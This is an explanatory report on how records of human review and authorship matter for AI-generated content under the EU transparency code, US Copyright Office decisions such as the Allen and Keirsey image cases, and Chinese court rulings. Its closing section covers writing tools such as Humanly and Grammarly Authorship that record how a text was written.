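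The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* drops the requirement to demonstrate review of the texts. Signatories need a policy for human review or editorial control, which must identify the person or organisation with editorial responsibility and outline the measures and staff assigned to the work. The code explicitly exempts them from documenting individual reviews, though they may record more if they wish.

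Newspapers, broadcasters and other media service providers already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can use their existing procedures instead of meeting these requirements. The policy requirement applies to all other signatories, such as a listed company publishing reports for investors.

A signatory can meet the code's record-keeping requirement with a policy, although the Commission says in its guidelines that merely having a policy does not count as review. The two documents are compatible because the publisher must still have each text reviewed, but it doesn't have to create any evidence of the review.

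Signing the code still brings an advantage, because authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have carried out its measures. The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that assessment the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That figure includes both companies that provide AI systems and companies that use them, so it does not show how many publishers signed.

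Publishers that have not signed the code must demonstrate compliance by other means, and national authorities will judge whether those are adequate. The European Commission suggests that these publishers compare their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Records of individual reviews might be useful to them, even though signatories don't have to keep any.

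### The case for asking less

How long it takes to keep records depends on what they contain. At a local news site that publishes 40 AI-assisted items a day, an editor who spends one minute per item entering a date and a file reference would spend 40 minutes a day, though publishing software could probably do most of this automatically. Spending five minutes per item on a note of the facts checked would take 200 minutes, or nearly half an editor's working day. A small newsroom might reasonably prefer to spend that time checking more facts.

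Press freedom is a more serious concern. If the law required a file on every article, officials investigating a missing label could ask who had approved a story about the government, what that person had changed and when. Even if officials did not misuse the answers, editors would know they could be asked for them. The European Commission says in the final code that the commitment on review must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalistic sources.

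Source protection is a good argument against compulsory notes on fact-checking. A useful note might read "figure confirmed by phone with an official at the health ministry", which could help an investigator identify the official even without a name. A newspaper could leave confidential sources out of the note, but then the note would not show how the editor had verified the most sensitive claim.

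These arguments are weaker against the two items that the drafters removed. The date of a review and the file name of the approved version would rarely reveal a source, and they would disclose far less about editorial work than drafts or comments would. The legal argument seems stronger, because Article 50(4) of the Act requires review and editorial responsibility but does not mention records. The drafters could fairly doubt whether a code meant to help people comply should add a duty that the legislature left out.

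Concern for the press also does not explain why the final code excuses other businesses. A company that publishes AI-generated sustainability reports may have trade secrets, but it seldom has confidential journalistic sources. The drafters could have kept the date and version reference for such companies and let media companies use their own procedures. Small businesses would still have had some extra work, but very little if they published only a handful of reports a year.

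### How an authority could check

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product rules, will handle most cases under Article 50(4). They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. The European Commission says authorities may count measures taken under the code in a publisher's favour when they set a fine.

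Suppose an authority receives a complaint about an unlabelled article citing a nonexistent scientific paper. The authority must first establish that AI generated or altered the text, since a journalist who invents a paper unaided has no labelling duty. If the publisher admits using AI but says an editor reviewed the article, the fake paper is good evidence against that claim, because even a brief fact-check should have included a search for the title. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the editor may have checked several other claims and missed this one.

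The authority could ask the editor how they reviewed the article. An editor who had reviewed it a week earlier could probably name the claims that seemed doubtful and the sources used to check them. After six months, that editor might remember no more than one who falsely claimed to have reviewed it. Emails, search histories and the publishing system's edit log could help if they still existed, but the code does not require publishers to keep them for each text.

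The staffing overview offers another check, at least for signatories that must write one. Suppose a website has two reviewers who each work seven hours a day, or 840 minutes in total. If it publishes 30 AI-generated articles daily, they have up to 28 minutes for each. If it publishes 600, they have 84 seconds, which is too little to read a long article and verify its facts. The calculation can expose a review policy that nobody could carry out, but it cannot show that reviewers who had 28 minutes per article used them.

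An authority could also sample published articles and look for errors. Suppose 10% of a website's AI drafts contain a false claim that a quick search would expose, and a careful reviewer corrects four out of five such drafts. In a sample of 50 published articles, the authority would expect about five faulty ones if nobody had reviewed them and about one if the reviewer had. To tell these cases apart, the authority would need some idea of how often the drafts were wrong.

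The method becomes weaker as models improve. If only 1% of drafts contain such an error, and errors occur independently, there is about a 60% chance that 50 unreviewed articles will contain none. The website would then look careful even though it had skipped the review. Its articles would mostly be accurate, but publishing them without a label would still break the law.

The records in the December draft would mostly not have solved the problem, because an approval record does not show what the approver examined, and a publisher could have filled in the fields automatically. Still, 600 approvals by one editor in a single day would have suggested cursory review, and a review dated after publication would have been stronger evidence of poor practice.

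The version reference would have been most useful for detecting AI changes after sign-off. An authority could have compared the approved file with the published article and, if they differed, asked who or what had made the changes. In the vaccine example, this comparison would have revealed the missing age group. If the newspaper has kept only the published version, the authority cannot tell whether the editor approved the error or the AI introduced it five minutes later. Publishers can still keep approved versions voluntarily, and software can do this with little extra work.

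## Two AI images before the US Copyright Office

Under the European rule, a publisher can avoid labeling the text by having a person review it. Reviewing the text does not make that person its author, however, and US copyright protects only what a person has authored. The US Copyright Office has applied this requirement to two AI-generated images. It registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese", which took about ten minutes to make, after the applicant sent a video of the edits. It refused to register "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a prize-winning picture that took at least 624 prompts, because its maker insisted on claiming all of it.

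### The human authorship rule

The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship", and every court that has considered the matter has held that the author must be human. Stephen Thaler, the plaintiff in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, had named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. It noted that much of the Act, such as the rule that copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, makes sense only for people.

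The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so the appeals court did not decide how much would be enough for copyright. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March that neither the courts nor the Office had set a clear threshold.

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words or shapes, but not ideas. The Office gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. That person supplies an idea, but the machine determines the words, rhymes and structure. A person's own expression needs only a little creativity to qualify for protection.

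In January 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Office published a report on AI and copyright. The Office concluded that existing law was adequate. Using AI as an assisting tool does not take away an author's copyright, purely AI-generated material gets none, and cases in between depend on their facts. Prompts alone are not enough for copyright, because they convey ideas and the outputs are too unpredictable. But people can hold copyright in their creative changes to an output, or in their creative selection, coordination or arrangement of the material in it.

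The Office treated tools that regenerate one region of an image more favourably than prompts alone. In a passage quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the Office wrote that these tools can let the user control which elements appear and where. Whether the result is original enough still depends on the case.

Applicants must also disclose any AI-generated material that makes up more than a trivial part of the work, and exclude it from their claim. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* (2023) explains that a brief statement such as "generated by artificial intelligence" is enough. Applicants do not have to list their tools or estimate percentages. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, and presumably few of those applicants submitted an edit log.

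Copyright exists without registration, but a registration certificate creates a legal presumption that the claim is valid and the stated facts are true. Owners also generally need one before they can sue for infringement. But in a 2023 case in New Mexico, a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude somebody else's material. Applicants therefore have good reason to work out which parts of an AI-assisted picture are their own, and an edit log can help with that.

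### "A Single Piece of American Cheese"

Kent Keirsey is the founder and chief executive of Invoke, which sells image-generation software to businesses and professional artists. He used that software to make a picture of a figure with spaghetti hair, a third eye and a slice of melting cheese on its head.

The original prompt mentioned fractured glass, faces and spaghetti hair, but no cheese. According to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI*, which quotes Invoke's white paper on the project, the model produced three images from it. Keirsey picked one, enlarged it and made the remaining changes by inpainting, which means regenerating part of an image while preserving the rest. With Invoke's software, it works roughly like this:

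1. The user paints a mask over the region to replace, such as the top of the head.
2. The user describes what should go there and can adjust settings, including the choice of model.
3. The model generates new content for the region, using the edges, textures and colours in the image as a guide.
4. The software runs the model again over the seams, so that the new part blends in.
5. The user accepts one of the results or tries again.

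Invoke's help page *What are Inpainting and Outpainting?* (2024) describes the masking and blending. Keirsey went through the process more than 35 times in about ten minutes. He refined existing parts of the picture and added the third eye, the cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

In August 2024 the Office refused the application because it found too little human authorship. Invoke replied with a time-lapse video of the image's creation and an explanation of Keirsey's part in it. The company also had data from Provenance Records, a feature of its software that stores the models, reference images and settings in the image's metadata. The feature also saves a separate layer for each region the user accepts, so people can later see what each edit added.

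Patry Copyright Blog credits Provenance Records with enabling Invoke to show the Office the changes. Winshel's *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* describes the Office's registration letter and mentions only the video, so it is unclear how much the layers mattered. The video may well have been the better evidence, because it is hard to prove that somebody selected something without showing the alternatives. The layers preserve what Keirsey accepted, but a recording of his screen could also show what he rejected.

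The Office registered the image on 30 January 2025. The registration covers Keirsey's selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, but not the individual segments, which Invoke had not claimed. It therefore protects his decision to put melting cheese on that head, together with the third eye and the other additions, but another artist could probably copy the slice of cheese itself into a different picture without infringing this copyright.

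Keirsey is in much the same position as collage artists who cut pictures out of magazines. They can own the arrangement without owning the pictures, and Invoke had compared its image to a collage. A reader commenting on ChatGPT Is Eating the World found this outcome absurd, since Keirsey could have owned the cheese if he had drawn, painted or photographed it. Winshel points out that the strength of copyright in an arrangement like this will remain uncertain until someone sues for infringement.

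Invoke had a commercial interest in the outcome. Invoke (2025) announced a "landmark decision" in a press release that also promoted Provenance Records to businesses worried about owning their images. In its white paper, the company said it wanted to find the "floor", the least that the Office would accept, rather than make a masterpiece.

One success doesn't establish where that floor is, because a simpler set of choices might have been enough too. It also doesn't mean that ten minutes of editing will always qualify. Someone could spend ten minutes removing specks of dust and have nothing to register. The Office told Keirsey that similar applications would depend on their own facts, so the press release's word "precedent" is too strong.

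The Office refused and then accepted the same picture. Patry Copyright Blog describes the changes as slight and attributes the reversal to Invoke's demonstration of the creative choices behind them. That seems likely, but the Office had also just published its report with the favourable passage on region editing. Invoke's lawyers had argued the case further as well, and few applicants will have comparable legal help.

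### "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial"

In 2022 Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture of a futuristic opera, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. On 21 September he applied to register it, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office knew from news coverage that he had used Midjourney, so an examiner asked how he had used it and which prompts he had entered.

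Allen replied that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time. He chose one, used the "variations" feature to get four more in a similar style and composition, and selected an "acceptable" one. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

He would not disclose the prompts and described only the categories they covered, such as subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and era. He argued that revealing the wording could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works.

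Artists can have good reasons to keep their methods secret, but Allen's secrecy meant that the Office could not compare his words with the picture. His later court filings were more specific. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler as to When an AI-Generated Work* (2025) summarises his account, in which he asked for space helmets, a stage, an audience, a window onto the world outside and women in Victorian dresses performing opera.

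Allen may have provided these details too late. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the information the agency had, and Allen had not told the Office that he specified the dresses or the background. The details might not have helped him anyway, because a model could draw a woman in a Victorian dress and a space helmet in countless ways. Even with the fuller description, Midjourney determined most of the expression.

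Allen's work in Photoshop gave him a better claim, but he had not documented it well enough. He had removed a crack in the floor, a deformed tower, a dark scar in the cityscape and a blemish in the sky. An examiner wrote that he had added "new creative authorship", and in June 2023 the Office accepted that the edits contained enough of it to register. Three months later its Review Board, whose decision was final, said it lacked the information to decide whether they did.

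The U.S. Copyright Office was concerned about the tools Allen had used to fill the gaps. Photoshop's content-aware fill can create the missing areas with little or no input from the user. A before-and-after comparison would show new sky where the blemish had been, but not whether Allen had painted it. An edit log that distinguished brush strokes from automatic fills would have answered much of that question. The same problem arose with reviewer B, because the 24 new words came from a menu of suggestions.

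The Office refused Allen's application because he would not exclude what Midjourney had generated from his claim. It asked him to do so in October 2022 and refused the application that December. He twice asked it to reconsider. The Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023, adding that he could file a new application that disclaimed the AI-generated material.

The Office had already made a similar division for "Zarya of the Dawn", a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with pictures from Midjourney. Kashtanova kept a registration for the text and for the selection and arrangement of the images, but not for the images themselves. Allen would have gained much less from that approach because he had no text or page layout to claim. He would have owned only his retouching, and anyone could have copied the rest of the opera scene.

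### Whether approving an image can make someone its author

Allen sued the Office in September 2024. The case is called *Allen v. Perlmutter* because Shira Perlmutter heads the Office as Register of Copyrights.

Allen relies heavily on a comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera had recorded it. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. Allen says he too made creative choices and used a machine to carry them out. He adds that photographers have long been able to claim copyright in lucky shots, and that courts have never asked them to prove "sufficient control" over the result.

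The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 with *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*. It agrees that authors may use machines and need not make a work by hand. But it argues that Sarony decided what the camera would capture, while Allen described a scene and Midjourney determined how it would look.

As evidence, the Office cites Midjourney prompts and their results. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Midjourney warned in its instructions that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office also notes that photographers do not own everything in their photographs. An appeals court held that the copyright in a picture of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

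The Office dismisses the 624 attempts because copyright does not reward effort. In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory that hard work alone earns protection. According to the Office, the number even counts against Allen, because he had to keep trying until Midjourney happened to produce something he liked.

That last argument is weaker than it seems, because a wildlife photographer may also take 600 pictures to get one good one and is still clearly the author. A better reason to distinguish the photographer from someone prompting an AI is that the photographer chooses the position, framing and timing of every shot, including the bad ones.

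Allen also argues that an author can adopt results he did not control. He cites a 1951 appeals court decision about engravings based on old paintings. The judges suggested that if a clap of thunder startled a copyist into making a distinctive variation, he could adopt it and claim copyright in it. The U.S. Copyright Office responds that this remark was not part of the court's holding, and that it concerns people's own accidents, such as a slip of the engraver's hand, whereas Midjourney made the opera scene.

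The Office compares Allen to a home builder who gave a contractor a rough sketch of a floor plan and later approved the finished drawings. The court in that case held that the builder was not an author. An art collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one is not its author either. Allen concedes in his own motion that picking out a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

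People can be authors even when someone else carries out their instructions. In a case about a map, the plaintiff had assembled the source maps and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them. An appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer had only transcribed his expression. The builder's sketch, by contrast, left most of the decisions to the contractor.

The Office has the stronger argument on whether approving an image is enough to make someone its author. An editor-in-chief who approves an article takes responsibility for it but doesn't become its writer, and the same is true of someone who approves a picture. But the Office seems to understate Allen's influence. It claims that he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, yet it also describes the "variations" step, in which his choice of one image shaped the next four. He could therefore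 steer Midjourney a little, though he could not choose the details.

Choosing each part of a picture separately gave Keirsey far more control than Allen had when choosing between finished pictures. If Midjourney returned four images for each of Allen's 624 prompts, he chose from 2,496 pictures, plus the variations. If Keirsey had only two usable options for each of 35 regions, he could have made 2³⁵ different pictures, or more than 34 billion. The true number of options is unknown, and copyright protection doesn't depend on counting them.

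ChatGPT Is Eating the World objects that the Office's distinction is artificial, because inpainting also relies on prompts. This is a good objection for the individual parts, since the model made the cheese on request, just as Midjourney made the opera singers. But Invoke did not claim the cheese, and the Office registered only Keirsey's combination of such parts.

The distinction may become harder to apply with newer tools. In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office says the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that can edit an image step by step from plain-English instructions. A user of such a model could ask it to move one singer to the left, give her a red dress and leave everything else unchanged. A log of the prompts and successive images would match each instruction to a visible change, much as Keirsey's layers did. The Office does not say whether such edits would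 qualify, but the footnote means even a clear ruling against Allen might not settle the matter for artists who use current models.

No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Allen filed his last brief on 27 February, according to Artificial Inventor, a website that collects documents from his case and Thaler's. McBrayer, a law firm, expected a decision in the second or third quarter of the year. The motion was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared on 7 July.

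Even if Allen wins, he may not get his registration. The Office argues that the court could only send the application back to be reconsidered. The same would presumably apply to Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026 after the Office refused to register his photograph of a sunset, which AI software had redrawn in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Sahni has an unusually good record of his contribution, because anyone can compare the original photograph with the result. What he should disclaim is less clear, because the AI's brushwork covers a composition that came from his photograph.

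### What the records proved

Keirsey's records were useful because they connected particular choices to visible parts of the picture. The Office would have learned little from the number of edits alone, just as it learned little from the number of prompts in Allen's case. A log of Allen's 624 prompts might even have weakened his claim to the whole image by showing how often Midjourney's output didn't match them.

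Better records could still have helped Allen with a narrower claim. If he had saved his Photoshop work in layers that kept his own painting separate from the automatic fills, the Review Board might have been able to judge that work. But under the Office's rule, no record could have supported a claim to everything in the picture. The next section describes Chinese court cases in which missing records also mattered, though under a different legal test.

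The Office did not need to know whether either man had checked his picture for faults. It does not consider artistic merit, so neither Allen's prize nor Invoke's modest ambitions affected the outcome. If one of Keirsey's 35 regions had closely resembled another artist's illustration, his video would have shown him choosing and placing it, but not whether he had checked for a resemblance.

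## Chinese courts and the missing creation record

Chinese copyright law also requires a human author, but courts there have been more willing than the US Copyright Office to treat prompts and settings as a creative contribution. A claimant who can show careful prompting may win copyright in the whole picture, so records matter more in China. In 2023 a man surnamed Li won such a case with a video that re-created his portrait of a young woman step by step. Two later claimants, who had made pictures of a cat pendant and of butterfly-shaped chairs, lost after trying to re-create their work during their lawsuits.

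### *Li v. Liu*

Li made the portrait on 24 February 2023 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Two days later he posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu with the label "AI illustration". In March a blogger surnamed Liu used the portrait to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that carried Li's user number. Li sued.

Li gave the court the original image file and the video. The judgment, the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), describes what he did in it:

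1. He loaded a model for realistic Asian faces and an add-on file that adjusted its style.
2. He entered a prompt describing the woman, the evening light and the look of the film, and a "negative prompt" listing things to avoid. He then set several numbers, including a random seed of 2692150200, and generated a first picture.
3. He changed the weight of the add-on file to 0.75 and got a second picture.
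4. He changed the seed to 2692150199 and got a third.
5. He added words such as "shy" and "cool pose" to the prompt, and this produced the disputed picture.

The court accepted that Stable Diffusion had drawn essentially all the lines and colours. But it held that Li had designed the woman's appearance through his prompts, arranged the composition through the settings, and adjusted the results using his own taste. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70), a tenth of what Li had asked for.

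The US Copyright Office compares someone like Li to a client who commissions a painting. The Beijing court rejected that comparison because a painter has a will and adds personal judgement to the work, while an AI model does neither. That is a good reason not to call the model an author, but it doesn't show that Li determined what the picture looked like.

Some of Li's choices were also less personal than his long prompts make them seem. He had copied almost the entire negative prompt from an online forum. Changing the last digits of the seed gave him a new picture, but he couldn't have predicted how it would look. The words he added at the end, and his decision to stop there, are better evidence of his taste.

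Li's video was a later reconstruction of the original session. It was convincing because it ended with the disputed picture. Liu had no competing account, since she could not say where she had found the image. The Beijing Internet Court accepted Li's account "in the absence of contrary evidence".

### The cat pendant

The same court was less favorable to Zhou, a content creator who claimed copyright in an AI-generated picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant". According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had shared the picture in a group chat during a business partnership with a Beijing technology company. Zhou found the company using it in promotions in October 2023 and again in March 2024. The company replied that both sides had worked on the materials and the prompts.

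Zhou had no original generation records and offered a re-creation made with the same software during the lawsuit. The court dismissed it as an "after-the-fact simulation". Zhou had used the software's function for describing an image in words instead of rerunning the original prompts. The words therefore came from the finished pendant picture, and anyone with a copy of it could have produced them, including the company Zhou was suing. The law firm Linklaters adds in *China* that the court found the re-creation neither consistent nor comparable with the original process.

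The court applied the ordinary rule that whoever makes a claim must prove it. People who claim copyright in AI-generated work must explain, with evidence, their creative thinking, the commands they entered, and how they selected and changed the results. An appeal court upheld the decision, which the Beijing Internet Court announced on 16 September 2025.

Judge Wang Yanjie said in a comment on the case that the burden is essentially the same for a painting. But generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so a court has to look more closely at what the person contributed. The judge listed five kinds of evidence:

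- prompts
- records of successive versions
- sketches
- records of what the person selected
- records of what the person modified

A dated sketch of the pendant would have been especially useful to Zhou because it could have shown that the design existed before the software produced anything. Saved alternatives would have shown what Zhou rejected. Neither would have settled the company's claim to have helped unless the records also identified who made the sketch or typed the prompts.

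The court does not seem to have abandoned its earlier decision in *Li v. Liu*. Six days before announcing the pendant ruling, the Beijing Internet Court published *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of typical AI cases that lists *Li v. Liu* first. The two rulings are compatible if the court objected to the reconstruction because it could not be checked against the original process.

### The butterfly chairs

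Feng, a designer, used Midjourney in 2023 to make pictures of three translucent chairs shaped like butterflies. She posted them with her prompts on Xiaohongshu, hoping to interest furniture makers. One prompt described a children's chair with a jelly texture in the shape of a cute pink butterfly, on a light background. A company approached her about a licence, but the talks failed. The defendants then used her prompts to generate similar designs, modified them over several rounds, and manufactured the chairs.

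Feng asked for 200,000 yuan. The Zhangjiagang People's Court, in Jiangsu province, dismissed her claims on 19 March 2025, and she lost her appeal. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that she could not regenerate the three images in Midjourney, even with almost identical prompts, and acknowledged that its results were random. The court wanted clear documentation of the creative process, including distinctive choices and changes to the first output.

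Lawyers disagree about why Feng lost when Li had won. *AI-generated Content* (Zhang and Li, 2026) attributes the loss to evidence, because Feng had not kept the original records and her courtroom demonstration produced a significantly different image. Technology's Legal Edge stresses that she had claimed the unrefined first output of a short prompt. If that is right, a complete log would have hurt her case by showing one prompt and no revisions. Without the log, it is hard to tell how many attempts she made.

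Feng did have a contemporaneous record of sorts, since she had published her prompts with the pictures, but it did not contain enough information to repeat the process.

### What regeneration can test

Image generators of this kind start with random noise, like television static, and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. The seed is a number that determines the starting noise. Feng's prompt didn't specify the angle of the wings, the thickness of the legs and many other details, so a different seed produced a different chair.

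A fair attempt at regeneration needs much more than the prompt, as Li's case shows.

| What the record needs | What Li's video showed | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A named model file | Another model draws different things from the same words |
| Add-on files and their weights | One file, with a weight of 0.75 | They change the style or subject |
| Prompt and negative prompt | Both, in full | They guide the removal of noise |
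| Random seed | 2692150199 | It determines the starting noise |
| Steps, guidance scale and sampling method | 33 steps and a guidance scale of 9 | They determine how the software gets from noise to picture |
| Image size | A height of 768 pixels | It changes the starting noise and the composition |

The court's account of the steps omits the width and the sampling method. Li probably left both at the software's defaults, but someone using a different program would need to know them.

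A lost seed is practically impossible to recover by trial and error. If the software chose it from about 4.3 billion possibilities and a computer could test one every two seconds, testing them all would take about 270 years. Midjourney's model also runs on the company's servers, so even a user who has saved every setting depends on the company to keep the old version of the model available.

When the seed or the model version is missing, a failed regeneration is very weak evidence against the claimant, because an honest designer would fail too. A successful regeneration is strong evidence that the claimant has the original settings, since nobody would match a detailed picture by luck, but it doesn't show when the claimant got them. Some programs automatically save the settings inside the image file, and anyone who had received such a file could regenerate the picture.

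Successfully reproducing an image is also weak evidence of creativity. Someone could type "butterfly chair", save the seed and reproduce the result perfectly for years. Reproduction can also fail because a person did a lot of creative work by hand. In a case from Changshu, also in Jiangsu, a plaintiff surnamed Lin had made a picture with Midjourney and refined it in Photoshop. It showed half a heart on the water, completed by its reflection. Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) reports that the court protected the picture. Rerunning Lin's prompts could at best have reproduced it as it was before the Photoshop work.

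The courts also interpreted variation differently. In Li's case, changing a prompt or setting produced a different picture, and the court took this as a sign that different people would create different things. In Feng's case, nearly the same prompt produced different chairs, which counted against her because it suggested she had not controlled the design. The demonstrations differ in that Li changed his inputs on purpose, but one of those inputs was the seed, and changing it is just as arbitrary as the variation in Feng's chairs.

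### Should a claimant need a record?

The main argument for keeping records during the work is that people who reconstruct their process during a lawsuit already know what they need to prove and can invent reasons for every detail of the finished picture. A log made before the dispute is much less likely to have this problem, particularly if the software company holds a copy that the claimant cannot edit. The legal scholar 张 (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, would make a "creation record" necessary evidence of an author's original contribution, partly to prevent abuse of generative AI.

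A strict rule could refuse many real authors, though. Suppose 100 people claim copyright in AI-assisted pictures: 90 made the creative choices they describe, and ten are lying. Half of the honest claimants kept records, and none of the liars can produce convincing ones. A court that insists on records would reject all ten liars, but also 45 honest people, 82% of those it turned away. These numbers are invented, but the problem is serious whenever few authors keep records.

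Keeping a creation record was probably uncommon in 2023. Feng finished her chairs that August, and Zhou's pendant existed by October at the latest. *Li v. Liu*, the first Chinese ruling to protect an AI-generated image, came in late November, so neither of them could have known what a court would later want to see.

A more forgiving court would treat a record made during creation as the best evidence, but would also consider original files, dated posts, messages and testimony. It could ask for more evidence when the other side offers a plausible competing account, as the company did in Zhou's case. The Beijing court has accepted in another AI case that demanding evidence of creation can be unreasonable for some content, according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*.

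This approach would still have required Zhou to offer something better than a description of the finished picture. It might have helped Feng more if she had messages or rejected versions that showed how she reached the design. Keirsey had a time-lapse video to show the US Copyright Office, but few people film themselves working in case someone copies the result. Software that kept records automatically would also reduce the problem, and the Beijing court has urged the industry to make AI output easier to trace.

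### The Shanghai prompts and the rulings of 2026

In November 2025 a Shanghai court considered whether prompts themselves could be protected by copyright. A company had written six sets of them for Midjourney in 2022, asking for subjects such as a turquoise butterfly on papyrus in the style of the artist Alphonse Mucha. The company later found nearly identical pictures on the defendants' social media account. It also found a Midjourney account that had used exactly the same prompts.

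The Huangpu District People's Court dismissed the claim. It regarded the prompts as unordered lists of common artistic terms, which expressed ideas and lacked originality. In a passage translated by Sookman (2026) in *Copyright in AI Prompts*, the court says that human input must be "creative, not merely laborious". Someone who spends hours rearranging stock phrases may therefore have a long prompt log but no copyright. The court did not rule out protection for more distinctive prompts. 万 and 李 (2026) argue in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* that even elaborate instructions do not necessarily determine the output or make it original.

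The company also could not prove that the defendants controlled the Midjourney account, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026), and better prompts would not have solved this. The prompts matched word for word, but a prompt log usually identifies an account, not the person using it. A publisher whose staff share a login could have the same problem if it later has to show which editor worked on a text.

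The Shanghai High People's Court has since presented the ruling as a typical case, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. Such cases guide lower courts but do not bind them. The lawyers Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Intellectual Property 2026* that Chinese courts have moved from accepting basic selection to demanding rigorous creation records.

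Courts still protected AI-assisted work in 2026 when people had done much of the work themselves. *China Court Decision On AI Copyright Creation And Copying* (Redfearn, 2026) describes a criminal case in Guangzhou against two people who had copied and resold more than 1,700 short dramas. The court rejected their defence that the dramas were generated automatically and therefore unprotected, because the creators had supplied original scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts.

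China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Views differed too much for the court to address whether AI-generated content can have copyright, 安 (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. The opinions do require AI developers who deny infringing someone's rights to produce evidence such as the sources of their training data and records of the training process.

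In October a court in Wuhan published a decision about a 47-episode drama whose pictures and voices were mostly AI-generated. Another company had renamed it and reposted every episode within a day of its release. 何 and 郑 (2026), in *改名“搬运”AI微短剧是否构成侵权*, report that the court examined the whole production, from the script and storyboard prompts to the choice of clips and the final editing. It found that the creators had controlled the result, and awarded the company behind the drama 20,000 yuan.

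The judge advised creators to keep scripts, draft prompts, generation records, original project files and proof of first publication. A studio making 47 episodes will have most of these anyway, because its staff need them for their work. Someone who makes a single picture in an evening, as Feng may have done, has to save them on purpose.

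## Tools that record how a text was written and checked

Few people save evidence of their work in case someone later disputes it, but software can save it for them. Several writing tools now record how a text was written, mostly so that students can show teachers they wrote their own essays. Publishers can use the same records, but they usually also want to know whether anyone checked the text, and most of these tools record that poorly.

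### From keystrokes to a certificate

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLY*, describe an open-source writing platform released in July. It works roughly like this:

1. Whoever sets the task, such as a teacher or an editor, chooses the rules. These cover time limits, length, pasting, and whether the writer may use AI to chat, to polish the text, for both or not at all.
2. The writer works in Humanly's own editor. It records typing, deletions, pastes, formatting changes and requests to the AI assistant, as well as each time the writer leaves the window or returns.
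3. The software turns these events into a readable log with 27 kinds of entry, and into a replay that shows the text growing and changing.
4. When the writer finishes, Humanly puts the log, the replay, the rules and some statistics on typed, pasted and AI-assisted text into a certificate. It signs selected fields so that readers can check whether anyone has altered them.

The certificate covers only what happened inside Humanly, and Zhu and colleagues say it is not a verdict on authorship. A typing record shows that a person typed the text, but not that they composed it or judged whether it was right.

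Humanly also tries to detect automated typing. In a test, its detector flagged 17 of 20 sessions in which an AI agent operated the editor, and none of the 17 in which a person did. But 17 human sessions are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 16% of human sessions would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in a test of that size.

The most interesting events for a reviewer are probably the writer's departures from the window, because looking up a fact usually means opening something else. Humanly logs when the writer left and came back, but not what they looked at in between. It also treats frequent exits as one of five "anomaly patterns" that may need inspection. That makes sense in an exam, but it would presumably flag an editor who opened fifteen sources while checking an article and not one who looked nothing up.

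Grammarly Authorship, a commercial tool announced in August 2024, works inside Google Docs and Microsoft Word. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, it records typing and, with the user's permission, reads the clipboard to identify where pasted text came from. The user gets a report with the text colour-coded by source, the time spent writing, and a replay.

Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes Grammarly's report on an article its writer had honestly typed. The report classed 92% of the text as typed directly and 3% as edited with spelling and grammar corrections. Another 2% came from a CBS News article the writer cited. The remaining 3%, classed as "unknown", was the opening sentence, which the writer had copied from another editor before switching on the tracking.

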